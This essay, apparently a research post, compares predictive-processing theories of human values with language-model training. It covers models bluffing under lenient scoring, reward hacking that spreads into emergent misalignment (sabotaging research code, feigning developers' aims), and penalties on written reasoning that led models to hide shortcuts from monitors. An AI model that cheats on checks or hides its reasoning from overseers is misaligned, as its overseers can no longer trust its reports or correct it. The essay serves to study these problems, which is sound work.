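The first stage of a model's training is a bit like the child's learning subsystem, but it affects behaviour more directly. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes gives the example of seeing Ahmed queue for ice cream. You learn what Ahmed wants and what happens to people in the queue, but this gives you no reason to join it unless you already want ice cream. Most people do feel some pull to do what others are doing, which Byrnes attributes to social instincts. A base model needs no such pull to imitate people, because its predictions become what it writes, whether it is predicting an honest person or a liar.

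Fine-tuning resembles the grandmother's example, except that the model doesn't have to admire anyone.

Rewards can teach the wrong lesson to a model as they can to a child. Suppose a model doesn't know the answer to a question, and its best guess has a 30% chance of being right. Raters give 1 point to an answer that looks right, 0 to one they can see is wrong, and half a point to "I don't know". If they catch a fraction q of the wrong answers, a guess presented as fact earns on average

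0.3 + 0.7 × (1 − q)

Suppose a model that doesn't know an answer has a 30% chance of guessing it, and raters give one point for any answer they believe is right and half a point for "I don't know". Bluffing then earns more on average than admitting ignorance if raters catch fewer than about 71% of wrong answers, so careless raters teach the model to bluff. An automatic check might catch every wrong answer, but if it gives nothing for "I don't know", bluffing still earns an average of 0.3 points, while admitting ignorance earns 0. Deducting a point for each wrong answer would lower the average for bluffing to −0.4 and make honesty the better choice. Whether training rewards this kind of honesty therefore depends on how developers design the scoring.

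The child's reaction can also begin earlier than the model's reward. According to Byrnes's theory, she can feel uneasy while still planning the lie. Raters and automatic checks normally score what a model produces, so an undetected lie gets the same reward as it would if it were true. Developers could try to detect and penalise dishonest thoughts inside the model, but Byrnes warns that this might train it to hide them.

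### Why Byrnes expects reward to make AI ruthless

Byrnes thinks today's models are mostly benign because they imitate people, most of whom aren't ruthless. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, published in February 2026, he argues that superintelligent AI would lie, cheat and manipulate whenever this served its goals, unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. His reasoning goes like this:

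1. An AI that invents new sciences or runs companies for years can't be acting at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. In practice there are two explanations. Either it does what a skilled person would do, or it looks for actions that bring about a result it is aiming for, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.
3. Imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know.
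4. A superintelligent AI would therefore have to rely on consequentialism.
5. A search for whatever achieves a result will use any available means, including deception, so the AI will be ruthless by default.

In an AI that pursues results, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying", and a goal of making someone happy might lead the AI to drug them. People also pursue results, but Byrnes thinks social instincts stop most of them from being ruthless. He researches how to give an AI's reward a similar effect.

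In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes applies this to the stages of training. In his account, a model picks up both nice behaviour and a lot of muddled or bad-tempered behaviour from human text. Most of the nice behaviour stays nice when circumstances change, but a little of it would turn into betrayal given the chance. Rewards from raters remove much of the muddled or bad-tempered behaviour but can't separate the two kinds of nice behaviour, which look the same. Automatic checks then reward success by any means, which favours the kind that would turn into betrayal. Byrnes calls this picture oversimplified and doesn't measure the proportions, though he cites users' reports that the reasoning models of the time lied and cheated more than earlier ones.

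Step 5 is more convincing for a system that learns from reward alone than for one that starts from human text. Suppose a base model is 1,000 times as likely to solve a problem honestly as by cheating. Under the penalised objective in the previous section, with b = 1, cheating would have to earn about 7 points more than honesty before the two became equally likely. Without the penalty, any reward advantage could eventually make cheating more likely than honesty if training continued long enough. How ruthless a model becomes should therefore depend on how often cheating earns more than honesty and how far training moves the model from its starting point.

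### Could human-like goals survive?

Some commenters on Byrnes's essay think reward training could produce an AI that pursues results but keeps human-like goals, because the AI starts from imitation. One thinks there is a more than 50% chance that a model would stay nice if developers continued "character training", which teaches it a particular set of traits, alongside the other training. People often interpret new experiences through their existing values, which strengthens those values, and a model might do the same.

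Byrnes bases his answer on a thought experiment in which millions of models are sealed in a box with a virtual world to explore and must invent one new field of knowledge after another for thousands of years. He doubts that language models could do this. If they could, they would have to keep changing their weights, and they would need some way of selecting which new ideas to keep. If ideas were selected by their results, the influence of human text would fade and the models would become ruthless. If they weren't, mistakes would pile up and the models would get worse at everything.

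The commenter replies that developers could reserve a fixed share of the updates for character training, so that its influence never faded. That seems right about the amount of training, but somebody still has to judge whether the models are being honest. In the sealed box, that might mean judging claims in a science no human understands.

Another commenter points out that evolution also selected for success, yet most people aren't ruthless. Our ancestors lived among people who were good at spotting fakes, so the easiest way to seem caring may have been to care. AIs that judged one another's honesty could create similar pressure. Byrnes replies that people can easily keep two stories straight, as they do when they switch between talking about the characters in a TV show and the actors who play them. He also notes that evolution could try out many reward functions over many generations, whereas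 programmers normally write one. They disagree partly about how often a very capable liar would get caught, which is the fraction q in the bluffing model example.

### Can culture supply values without innate drives?

Two other accounts of human values make reward look less dangerous. One is shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed from predictive processing and reinforcement learning. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, summarises their example of someone whose reward centre activates when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. The result is a "shard", an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations.

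If this theory is right, people come to value the things that led to reward, such as their friends, and not just reward. Training that rewards honest answers might give a model a habit of honesty that persists when nobody is checking. This is a good reply to step 5, because a system shaped by rewards need not seek them. But training that rewards bluffing could create a bluffing shard just as easily. The theory also still relies on an innate response in people, because the friend's smile was rewarding before the person learned anything from it.

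Beren Millidge, who worked on several of the comparisons between predictive coding and backpropagation, gives culture a larger role in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023). Innate rewards are strong when people are hungry or in danger, but they are often too sparse to guide people in a comfortable life. According to Millidge, people then use their model of the world, built largely from language, to work out what they should do. Someone wondering whether to return a lost wallet can predict what an honest person would do, and then do it. The cortex can also influence the brain's rewards, so that acting honestly starts to feel good in itself.

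In this model, when people often encounter two ideas together, the ideas become linked, and liking one makes people more inclined to like the other. Millidge uses this to explain why political opinions come in bundles even when they have no logical connection, but describes the account as speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects".

If Millidge is right, pretraining on human text should give a model concepts of honesty, kindness and fairness much like ours, because we got ours in largely the same way. Millidge considers this the easiest of three problems. The other two are getting reinforcement learning to make the model pursue those concepts, and preventing the model's own search for high scores or manipulation by people from distorting them. Models might be better than us, since they can learn the ideals people write about without inheriting the drives that tempt people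 to break them. But they also learn from text that describes many successful liars.

Byrnes would object that a person can understand a value without living by it. He writes that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths to care about others only made them better at faking empathy. If so, people, at least, need drives that some of them lack to turn an understanding of honesty into honest behaviour. But a base model can write honestly without such drives, so Millidge's optimism is more plausible for models before reward training than the human case alone would suggest.

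An earlier argument relied even more heavily on imitation. Ratoff's *Can the predictive processing model of the mind ameliorate the value-alignment problem?* (2021) argued that AI built on predictive processing would be safer. As Millidge summarises it in *Clarifying Value Alignment in Predictive Processing* (2022), such an AI would learn to predict mostly moral human behaviour and would then behave that way too. Millidge agreed that a pure imitator would probably be safe, but thought it would be largely useless because we already have plenty of average humans. Chatbots have since made that objection look much weaker. Millidge's other objection still stands. A designer can make the system pursue any goal by choosing its prior preferences, so the safety in Ratoff's argument comes from the human data.

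### Can models go far beyond what people know?

The third step of Byrnes's argument is that imitation can't take an AI far beyond human knowledge. In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira on the podcast *Doom Debates*, he attributed models' success at Olympiad mathematics to their training data, since people have published tens of thousands of Olympiad problems and a limited number of techniques can solve them.

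This explanation is harder to apply to later results. In May 2026, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. That conjecture gave a simple condition under which a polynomial map could always be undone by another polynomial map. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

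Models could not have copied these answers, because nobody had written them down. But they could have learned from people how to reason about such problems, then tried more approaches than any mathematician has time for. Either way, it is no longer plausible that models can solve only problems much like those in their training data.

Byrnes's more careful claim has not been refuted. He told Shapira that a model might well invent a new mathematical concept, but doubted that it could build a whole field on that concept while its weights stayed the same. In the comments on his essay, he imagines a long series of people trying to invent linear algebra, each working for an hour and leaving notes for the next. He thinks they would fail because nobody would have time to absorb the earlier ideas well enough to add to them. Finding a counterexample or a proof can be extremely hard and still not require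 this kind of accumulation.

It also matters how much of this success came from reward. Byrnes cites research suggesting that a base model can usually find a reward-trained model's answer within a thousand attempts, and therefore that reward training contributes only about ten bits (2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000). He says he might be confused if reward-trained models stayed benign while producing answers that their base models had perhaps a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of finding. OpenAI and Anthropic could help settle this by measuring how often their base models solve the unit distance and Jacobian problems. If most of the success came from imitation, then imitation can produce more capable AI than Byrnes expected, and AI that is benign for the reasons he gives could be more capable too. If most of it came from reward, powerful reward-driven models already exist, and researchers can test whether they are ruthless.

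Mathematics is unusually well suited to reward training because a computer can often check a proof. We have no comparable check for a model's honesty, so reward training could make models excellent at mathematics without making them more honest.

### Knowing what honesty is and being honest

The analogy between people and models works best for concepts. Both learn the concept of honesty largely by predicting, and from much the same language. If people consider a misleading truth nearly as bad as a lie, for example, we have reason to expect a model to represent the two similarly.

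The analogy fails at the step from having a concept to acting on it. People need a motive to take that step, which, if Byrnes is right, depends on innate social reactions, whereas a base model needs no motive. A model's lack of social instincts therefore doesn't show that it is dishonest. Most people who sound kind mean well, but we can't assume the same of a reward-trained model. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) warns that training on human feedback constrains behaviour without necessarily producing human-like motives "under the hood". If it doesn't produce them, explaining a model's behaviour by its beliefs and desires may not help us predict what it does next.

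A child who is punished only for the lies that get found out may come to value either honesty or not getting caught, and the same is true of a model. This similarity comes from reinforcement and has little to do with prediction.

### Can an AI tell what a predictive mind wants?

Value learning raises a different difficulty, because we can't see what someone wants. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains tuna, so an AI that misjudges his beliefs will misjudge his values too.

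Jan Kulveit argued in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018) that inferring people's values from their behaviour is even harder if the brain works by active inference. On that theory, people act to make their predictions come true, and their motives affect the world only through a generative model that also contains all their beliefs. So it may be impossible to separate motives cleanly from beliefs. Someone whose model strongly predicts failure and suffering may act in ways that bring them about, because this reduces prediction error. For example, a pianist who is sure she will fail an exam might stop practising and then fail. An AI that inferred her goals from her actions might conclude that she wanted to fail, and help her do it.

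Kulveit also suggests that a mind contains many parts, each acting to keep something like food or social status at the level it predicts. The parts compete, so an AI could influence what it learns by choosing when and how to ask. A smoker might give one answer about cigarettes after a medical check-up and another at a party. If the AI learns mainly from the part that produces speech and justifications, it may learn society's norms more than the person's own values. This is also a problem for Millidge's hope that models can learn our values from what we write.

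A commenter replied that beliefs and values are already hard to separate in ordinary decision theory, and mentioned a result called the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, people rank possible pieces of news. The value of a piece of news is the average utility of the outcomes it leaves open, weighted by their probabilities. Here are two descriptions of the pianist before her exam.

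| Result | Probability (first description) | Utility (first) | Probability (second) | Utility (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 0.25 | −1 | 0.125 | −2 |
| Pass | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Distinction | 0.25 | 1 | 0.375 | 0.67 |

To get the second description, we multiply each probability by (1 + utility/2) and divide each utility by the same amount, which leaves their product unchanged. The news that she didn't fail is worth 0.33 in the first description and 0.29 in the second. The news that she didn't get a distinction is worth −0.33 in the first and −0.40 in the second. Both descriptions still rank every possible piece of news in the same order. So an AI can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks failure and distinction are equally likely, or thinks distinction is three times as likely as failure but dreads failure more.

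So value learning needs some assumption about what people believe even if predictive processing is false. Kulveit answered that the rotation is a different and more limited problem, since it preserves the structure of the person's decisions. That seems right, because an AI could use either description of the pianist and still help her get what she prefers. If Kulveit's theory is correct, though, an AI that followed her behaviour could bring about a result she would hate.

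We would still need evidence that people act to confirm bad predictions. The pianist may have stopped practising only because she thought it was pointless, in which case the AI should tell her that practice helps. The commenter suggested testing animals, which are less likely to act this way to impress others. Suppose an animal is pushing an object towards a target, and false feedback makes the object seem further away than it is. When the feedback becomes accurate, an animal that mainly wants to reduce prediction error might push the object back to where it had seemed to be. That result wouldn't be conclusive, because the animal might just know the route from there better. The argument about the pianist also depends on active inference, which Kulveit gave a 60% chance of being a basic mechanism of the brain, compared with 95% for predictive processing as an account of perception.

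In 2019, Gordon Worley proposed using prediction error to define human values. On Worley's account, experiences feel good when the brain reduces prediction error and bad when error is high. This would explain why unpredictable people seem creepy and why losing familiar things hurts. It might also let researchers find out what people value by measuring brain activity, without guessing at the beliefs behind their behaviour.

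But a prisoner whose guards beat him at the same time every day can predict the beatings accurately, and they are still terrible. Worley could reply, as Friston did to the dark room problem, that some expectations are built in, such as being unhurt. In that case, those expectations contain the prisoner's values, and measuring the errors would be useful only if researchers knew which predictions they came from. Gershman (2025) uses a similar idea more narrowly in *Subjective functions*, which studies expected prediction error as something an agent could use to choose its own goals. This could help explain how people form new goals without reducing everything they value to prediction error.

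People who want to know a model's values face the same problem as an AI trying to learn human values. If a chatbot tells a patient that a dangerous drug is safe, it may be mistaken, or it may represent the danger correctly but give the answer that raters tended to like. Researchers can't tell which from one conversation. But they can run the same model thousands of times with one detail of the prompt changed and examine its internal activity each time, which nobody can do with a person.

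## Which findings of human psychology carry over to language models?

Researchers have tested whether several findings about people also hold for language models. When a model behaves as people do, the similarity could come from prediction, from the human writing it was trained on, or from post-training. The source matters because developers can change a model's training text or its rewards, but a similarity that came from prediction itself would appear in every language model.

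### Hallucination

Some people who lose their sight begin to see patterns, faces or small figures that aren't there. According to predictive processing, this happens because the brain goes on predicting what it will see, but the eyes no longer send errors to correct it. Some theorists describe all perception as hallucination that the senses constrain. Kulveit and colleagues think the same idea helps to explain why chatbots present false information as fact.

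A person's sensory input comes from one place at one time. Kulveit and colleagues compare pretraining to a life spent overhearing conversations that jump every few minutes to another year, setting and speaker. If you overheard that a woman had drawn her sword and threatened some heretics, you would have to keep open the possibilities that she was in a history book, a fantasy novel or a video game. Imaginary worlds would then seem about as real as the actual one. The researchers suggest presenting training documents in a more systematic order and helping models distinguish their own text from the user's.

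Researchers at OpenAI set out a rival account in 2025. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of an obscure chemist, and the training data doesn't contain it. A model with sensible probabilities spreads them over 365 dates, the software picks one, and the answer is almost certainly wrong. More context would not help, since the question is already clearly sincere and about a real person. Post-training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know, but most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, so guessing is rewarded, as bluffing was in the previous section.

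OpenAI's figures suggest that this matters a great deal. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1%, got 75% wrong and got 24% right. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got only 26% wrong and got nearly as many right (22%). The two models differ in other ways, so this is not a controlled comparison. But a lack of senses can't explain the difference, because neither model had any.

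The comparison with perception better fits another kind of mistake, in which a model misidentifies the kind of text it is processing and repeats a joke article as news. One could test this by training two models on the same documents and labeling each document with its source and date for only one of the models. The labels should reduce mistakes about satire but leave the chemist's birthday as uncertain as before. Prediction therefore explains why a model's false answers are plausible, and scoring seems to explain much of why the model gives them instead of admitting ignorance.

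### Do models know why they did something?

People are often wrong about their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people compare four identical pairs of stockings. As Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave its position as a reason. Petter Johansson and colleagues later had people choose between two photographs of faces, then secretly swapped the photographs. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many justified a choice they had not made.

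Wu repeated the trick with 50 people who were comparing chatbot answers, the kind of judgement that developers use in post-training. The participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate".

Wu then had fifteen models choose between two answers, and calmly told each model that it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. People do much worse, but the models could reread what they had written. When their first reply gave the choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false claim. Social pressure was far more effective than the false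 claim. When the user described the choice correctly but pushed the model to abandon it, the median model gave in 91.4% of the time.

Models also explain choices they had not made before answering. In an experiment in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told models to choose secretly from ten numbered options. A person who did this would have a particular option in mind, but the models did not. Every run had the same transcript up to that point, and therefore the same internal state, yet the models' later answers were spread across the ten options. The models then explained whichever answer a random draw from their probabilities had produced, so a model that said "seven" would give a reason for seven. When the researchers wrote a secret choice and a reason into the context beforehand, the models recovered both.

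#### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, looked for self-knowledge that a model could not get by reading its own text. The main experiment at Anthropic worked like this:

1. Ask a model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its internal activity just before it replies.
2. Subtract its average activity for other words. The remainder roughly represents the concept of bread.
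3. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its processing. Add the bread pattern to its activity and ask whether it detects anything.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions bread, and then identifies it correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

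Another of Lindsey's tests relates to efference copies, the brain's signals about its upcoming movements. When the researchers inserted the word "bread" into the model's turn where it made no sense, the model described it as an accident. When they also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activity, it tended to accept the word as intended. This model seems to have learned to check what it had been about to write, which serves part of the same function as an efference copy.

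Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, think that the models may detect only that something is odd. They added a condition in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its internal activity unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, often reported an injected thought here too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, the models still could not distinguish this condition from a real injection. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity was unusually strong could also detect injections, without introspecting in the usual sense.

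Whether the ability comes from pretraining or post-training depends on the task. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there had been one. They could compare training stages in OLMo 3.1 32B because its developers have published a version from each. Fine-tuning on example answers did not help, and the model began to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Post-training can also hide the ability. The finished Gemma model detected 10.8% of moderate-strength injections. When Macar and colleagues removed its learned tendency to refuse requests, it detected 63.8% and falsely reported an injection in 7.3% of trials without one.

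*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, November 2026) found more apparent introspection in base models. The researchers disturbed a model's activity during one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. A base version of OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time when the disturbance came at the first layer, against 11.1% by chance, but only 37.7% of the time when it came at a slightly later layer. A simple classifier that read the model's activity was right 37.2% of the time before any training. Because the disturbance leaves a trace that is easy to find, Rubin and colleagues caution that success on this task is weak evidence that a model can report how it reached an ordinary answer.

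In more ordinary self-reports, models often seem to infer their states from evidence that an outside observer could also see. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model had to write a "crazy" sentence and then estimate its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the software chooses tokens. The model generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting, just as a stranger reading the sentence might. Other evidence conflicts with this account. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'.

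Training can improve models' self-reports, but the method matters. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned to describe an internal signal learn to do so without using the signal, presumably by relying on something correlated with it. Changing the signal during training, so that models must use it to answer correctly, reduces this problem.

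The human finding carries over to models as a warning. A fluent reason is weak evidence that the speaker had access to the real cause. The relevant similarity between people and models seems to be limited access to that cause, not prediction. Models learn many plausible reasons from human writing, and post-training affects whether they report, deny or invent an inner state.

### Can one bad habit change a model's character?

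People partly work out who they are from what they have done. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, 76% of householders who had earlier agreed to display a small sign about safe driving later accepted a huge, ugly one in their front garden, compared with 17% of those who had not been asked before. A common explanation is that the small favour changed how they saw themselves. By the same reasoning, someone who cheats once might decide he is a cheat and start lying about other things. The human evidence is mixed, because people are also good at finding excuses that protect their self-image.

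Something that looks similar happens in language models. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. They called this emergent misalignment. Fine-tuning on the same code did not have this effect in a control where the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class.

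In November 2025, Anthropic found a similar spread in a model that had not been trained on examples of an assistant behaving badly. Researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on tasks where cheating was possible. After learning to cheat, the model also cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and tried to sabotage research code. Ordinary safety training on chats made it behave well in chats, but problems remained when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on those tasks worked better. It still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75–90%.

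These controls are hard to explain if cheating itself corrupts the model, but easier if training selects a character the model has already learned from human writing. Suppose a model assigns a 1% probability that the assistant is malicious and 99% that it is honest, and a malicious assistant is ten times as likely as an honest one to slip a flaw into somebody's code. By Bayes' rule, one example raises the probability of malice to 9%, two raise it to 50% and three to 91%. If the user asked for the flaw, an honest assistant is as likely to write it as a malicious one, so the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning adjusts weights in small steps and may not follow this calculation exactly, but the calculation shows why permission could make such a difference.

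Evidence also comes from inside models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open models using sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's activity into features that are each active only occasionally. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened features linked to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened some linked to safety and to being an assistant. Turning up individual features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought them almost back to normal. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination.

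The effect is less dependable than the first results suggested. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's experiment with open models. The models reliably learned to cheat, but they showed severe misalignment only on some tests, and inconsistently. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* also reported cheating, but without severe misalignment.

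*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a different weakness. A few good examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost at once and protect them from relapse, but this depended largely on the lengths of the answers in the training data. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) replies that matching the lengths removes the apparent immunity to relapse but not the misalignment, and that the mismatch was in the good answers, which the critics had generated themselves. That seems right, but the models still responded to answer length, which nobody would expect to affect a person's character.

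Some of the spread may be explainable without appealing to a character. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that after models were trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did little harm, successful cheating on tasks where it did serious harm rose from 28% to 78%. The tasks had similar structures, so the model may just have applied a habit more widely. That less easily explains why training on code should change a model's opinions about enslaving people.

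The human theory also involves people looking back on their own actions. Freedman and Fraser's householders could do this, but Betley's model was fine-tuned on code it had not written. The best explanation for the model's behavior is that it learned about villainous characters from human writing, and post-training made it more likely to produce text like theirs.

### Does punishment teach models to hide things?

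In 2011, the psychologists Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee compared young children at two West African schools. Children at the school with harsh physical punishments were more likely to lie about peeking at a toy, and better at keeping up the lie. A result from Google may seem to have the same explanation.

Monitors can check a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. Google discovered that in some training, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to this reasoning as well as to the answers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small run that was not part of any released model, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning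 them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

The 61% drop is in suspicious wording, not in the number of shortcuts the model mentioned. A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have shown a large improvement. If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126. The unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while the mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80.

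None of this requires fear, shame or a wish to deceive. Suppose a shortcut always passes the test and earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 20% of the time, and a shortcut that the reasoning mentions loses 0.75. With the formula for reinforcement learning from the section on wants, and b = 0.5, the probabilities change as follows. (The numbers are invented to resemble Google's.)

| What the model does | Probability before | Average reward with the penalty | Probability after, with the penalty | Probability after, without it |
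|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With the penalty, shortcuts become 28% more common, and the share that the model doesn't mention rises from 12.5% to 39%. Without the penalty, shortcuts become even more common, but the unmentioned share stays at 12.5% because training doesn't favour leaving them unmentioned. Bacteria become resistant to an antibiotic in much the same way, without any intent to hide from it. Google's comparison also fits this account, since wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning.

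Concealment can appear even when nobody punishes openness. Black and colleagues found that a model trained with a penalty for moving away from the original model could learn to cheat while its reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. One plausible reason is that the original model's reasoning usually described honest attempts, so keeping that style kept the penalty low while the change in behaviour earned the reward.

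Rewarding only good behaviour does not always work either, though a simple account of reward and punishment would suggest that it should. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* discusses an experiment in which training reinforced only solutions that avoided a shortcut. The model took more shortcuts afterwards, apparently because the reinforced reasoning had often considered them.

Developers can use the optimisation account without settling what the model wants. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the incident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) direct what a model learns from cheating that a monitor detects into a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In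 small models, this also prevented cheating that the monitor had missed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) introduced a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could replace stories about punishment.

Better safeguards against accidents would help too. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to this kind of pressure in about 8% of training episodes, and that this was at least the second such incident at Anthropic.

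A model could still acquire a general tendency to conceal things. To show this, researchers would need to see the model hide shortcuts in new settings where it had never been penalized for openness, or become more open when it had good evidence that nobody was reading. The Google figures don't test this because they come from the same training run that applied the penalty.

### Do models share human biases?

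People tend to stick with a decision because it was theirs, and some models do the same. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) found that models were less likely to change an answer when they could see that they had given it. This bias disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to another model. In that case, models changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

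Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to capture human choices in one model. They fine-tuned a language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical commentary, acknowledges that Centaur predicted people's choices better than every specialised model it was compared with. But it argues that Centaur leads towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition" and away from a theory of how people think.

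In the two-step task, participants make a choice that usually leads to one of two further choices, whose chances of reward drift over time. Some people plan using their knowledge of the task's structure, and others just repeat choices that were rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another critique, notes that Centaur reproduced the human pattern, with one cluster near each strategy and some mixtures in between. That is impressive, but a model could produce the right mixture of choices without either kind of thinking.

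In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, the neuroscientist Mariya Toneva (2026) gives an example of how prediction can mislead. Language models that have never received any sound can predict activity in the auditory cortex because longer written words usually have more sounds. When her group disrupted a model's information about word length, the model could no longer predict this activity. Critics of Centaur could reasonably ask for similar experiments on its choices.

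In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (May 2026), Binz, Akata and colleagues tested ordinary models on nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They measured how much probability each model gave to what each person did. Base models almost always predicted people's responses better than their post-trained versions did. The average drop was 0.11 standard deviations for instruction-following models and 0.14 for reasoning models. These effects are small, but the gap for instruction-following models in the Qwen family grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved.

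The gap was largest for experiments on language and reasoning. Base models learn from text by people who make mistakes, and training for correct answers probably removes some of those mistakes. Binz and colleagues tested whether the trained models were simply too certain of their answers, and found that this could not fully explain the gap. Giving a model a participant's age, nationality and other details barely changed how well it predicted that person.

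Post-training can also make models more human-like when that is its aim. Centaur improved on its base model by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments outside its training data. In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026), training on people's preferences did not in itself make a model's answers more like human ones and sometimes made them less so, evidently because people prefer answers that most people wouldn't write. Training on answers that people had written made a model's answers harder to distinguish from human ones.

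These results suggest that the resemblance comes from the training text. All the models in the comparison were first trained to predict the next token, and how closely they resemble people depends on what they were trained on afterwards. The results also measure how well a model predicts people's answers, which doesn't establish that it shares their biases. A good model of people should predict that a participant will fall for a trick question, but it might not fall for the question itself when a user wants the right answer.

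| Claim from human psychology | Evidence in models | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction by the senses, predictions become hallucinations | Two OpenAI models with similar accuracy gave wrong answers to 75% and 26% of questions, mainly because one declined far more often | Prediction makes false answers plausible; scoring in post-training encourages models to give them |
| People invent reasons for their choices | Models explain random choices; Claude Opus 4.1 identified about 20% of injected concepts, but other models confused injections with odd prompts | Limited access to the real cause, with plausible reasons from human text; post-training shapes the reports |
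| One bad act can spread through a person's self-image | Training on insecure code led to harmful answers on other subjects; permission prevented most of the spread; replications are inconsistent | Characters from human text, which post-training makes more or less probable |
| Punishment teaches concealment | Unmentioned shortcuts rose from 11.2% to 36.4% of the total under Google's accidental penalty | Optimisation in post-training, with no need for psychology |
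| People have characteristic biases | Base models predict human choices better than post-trained ones; training on human choices improves the predictions | Human-written training data; post-training usually weakens the resemblance |
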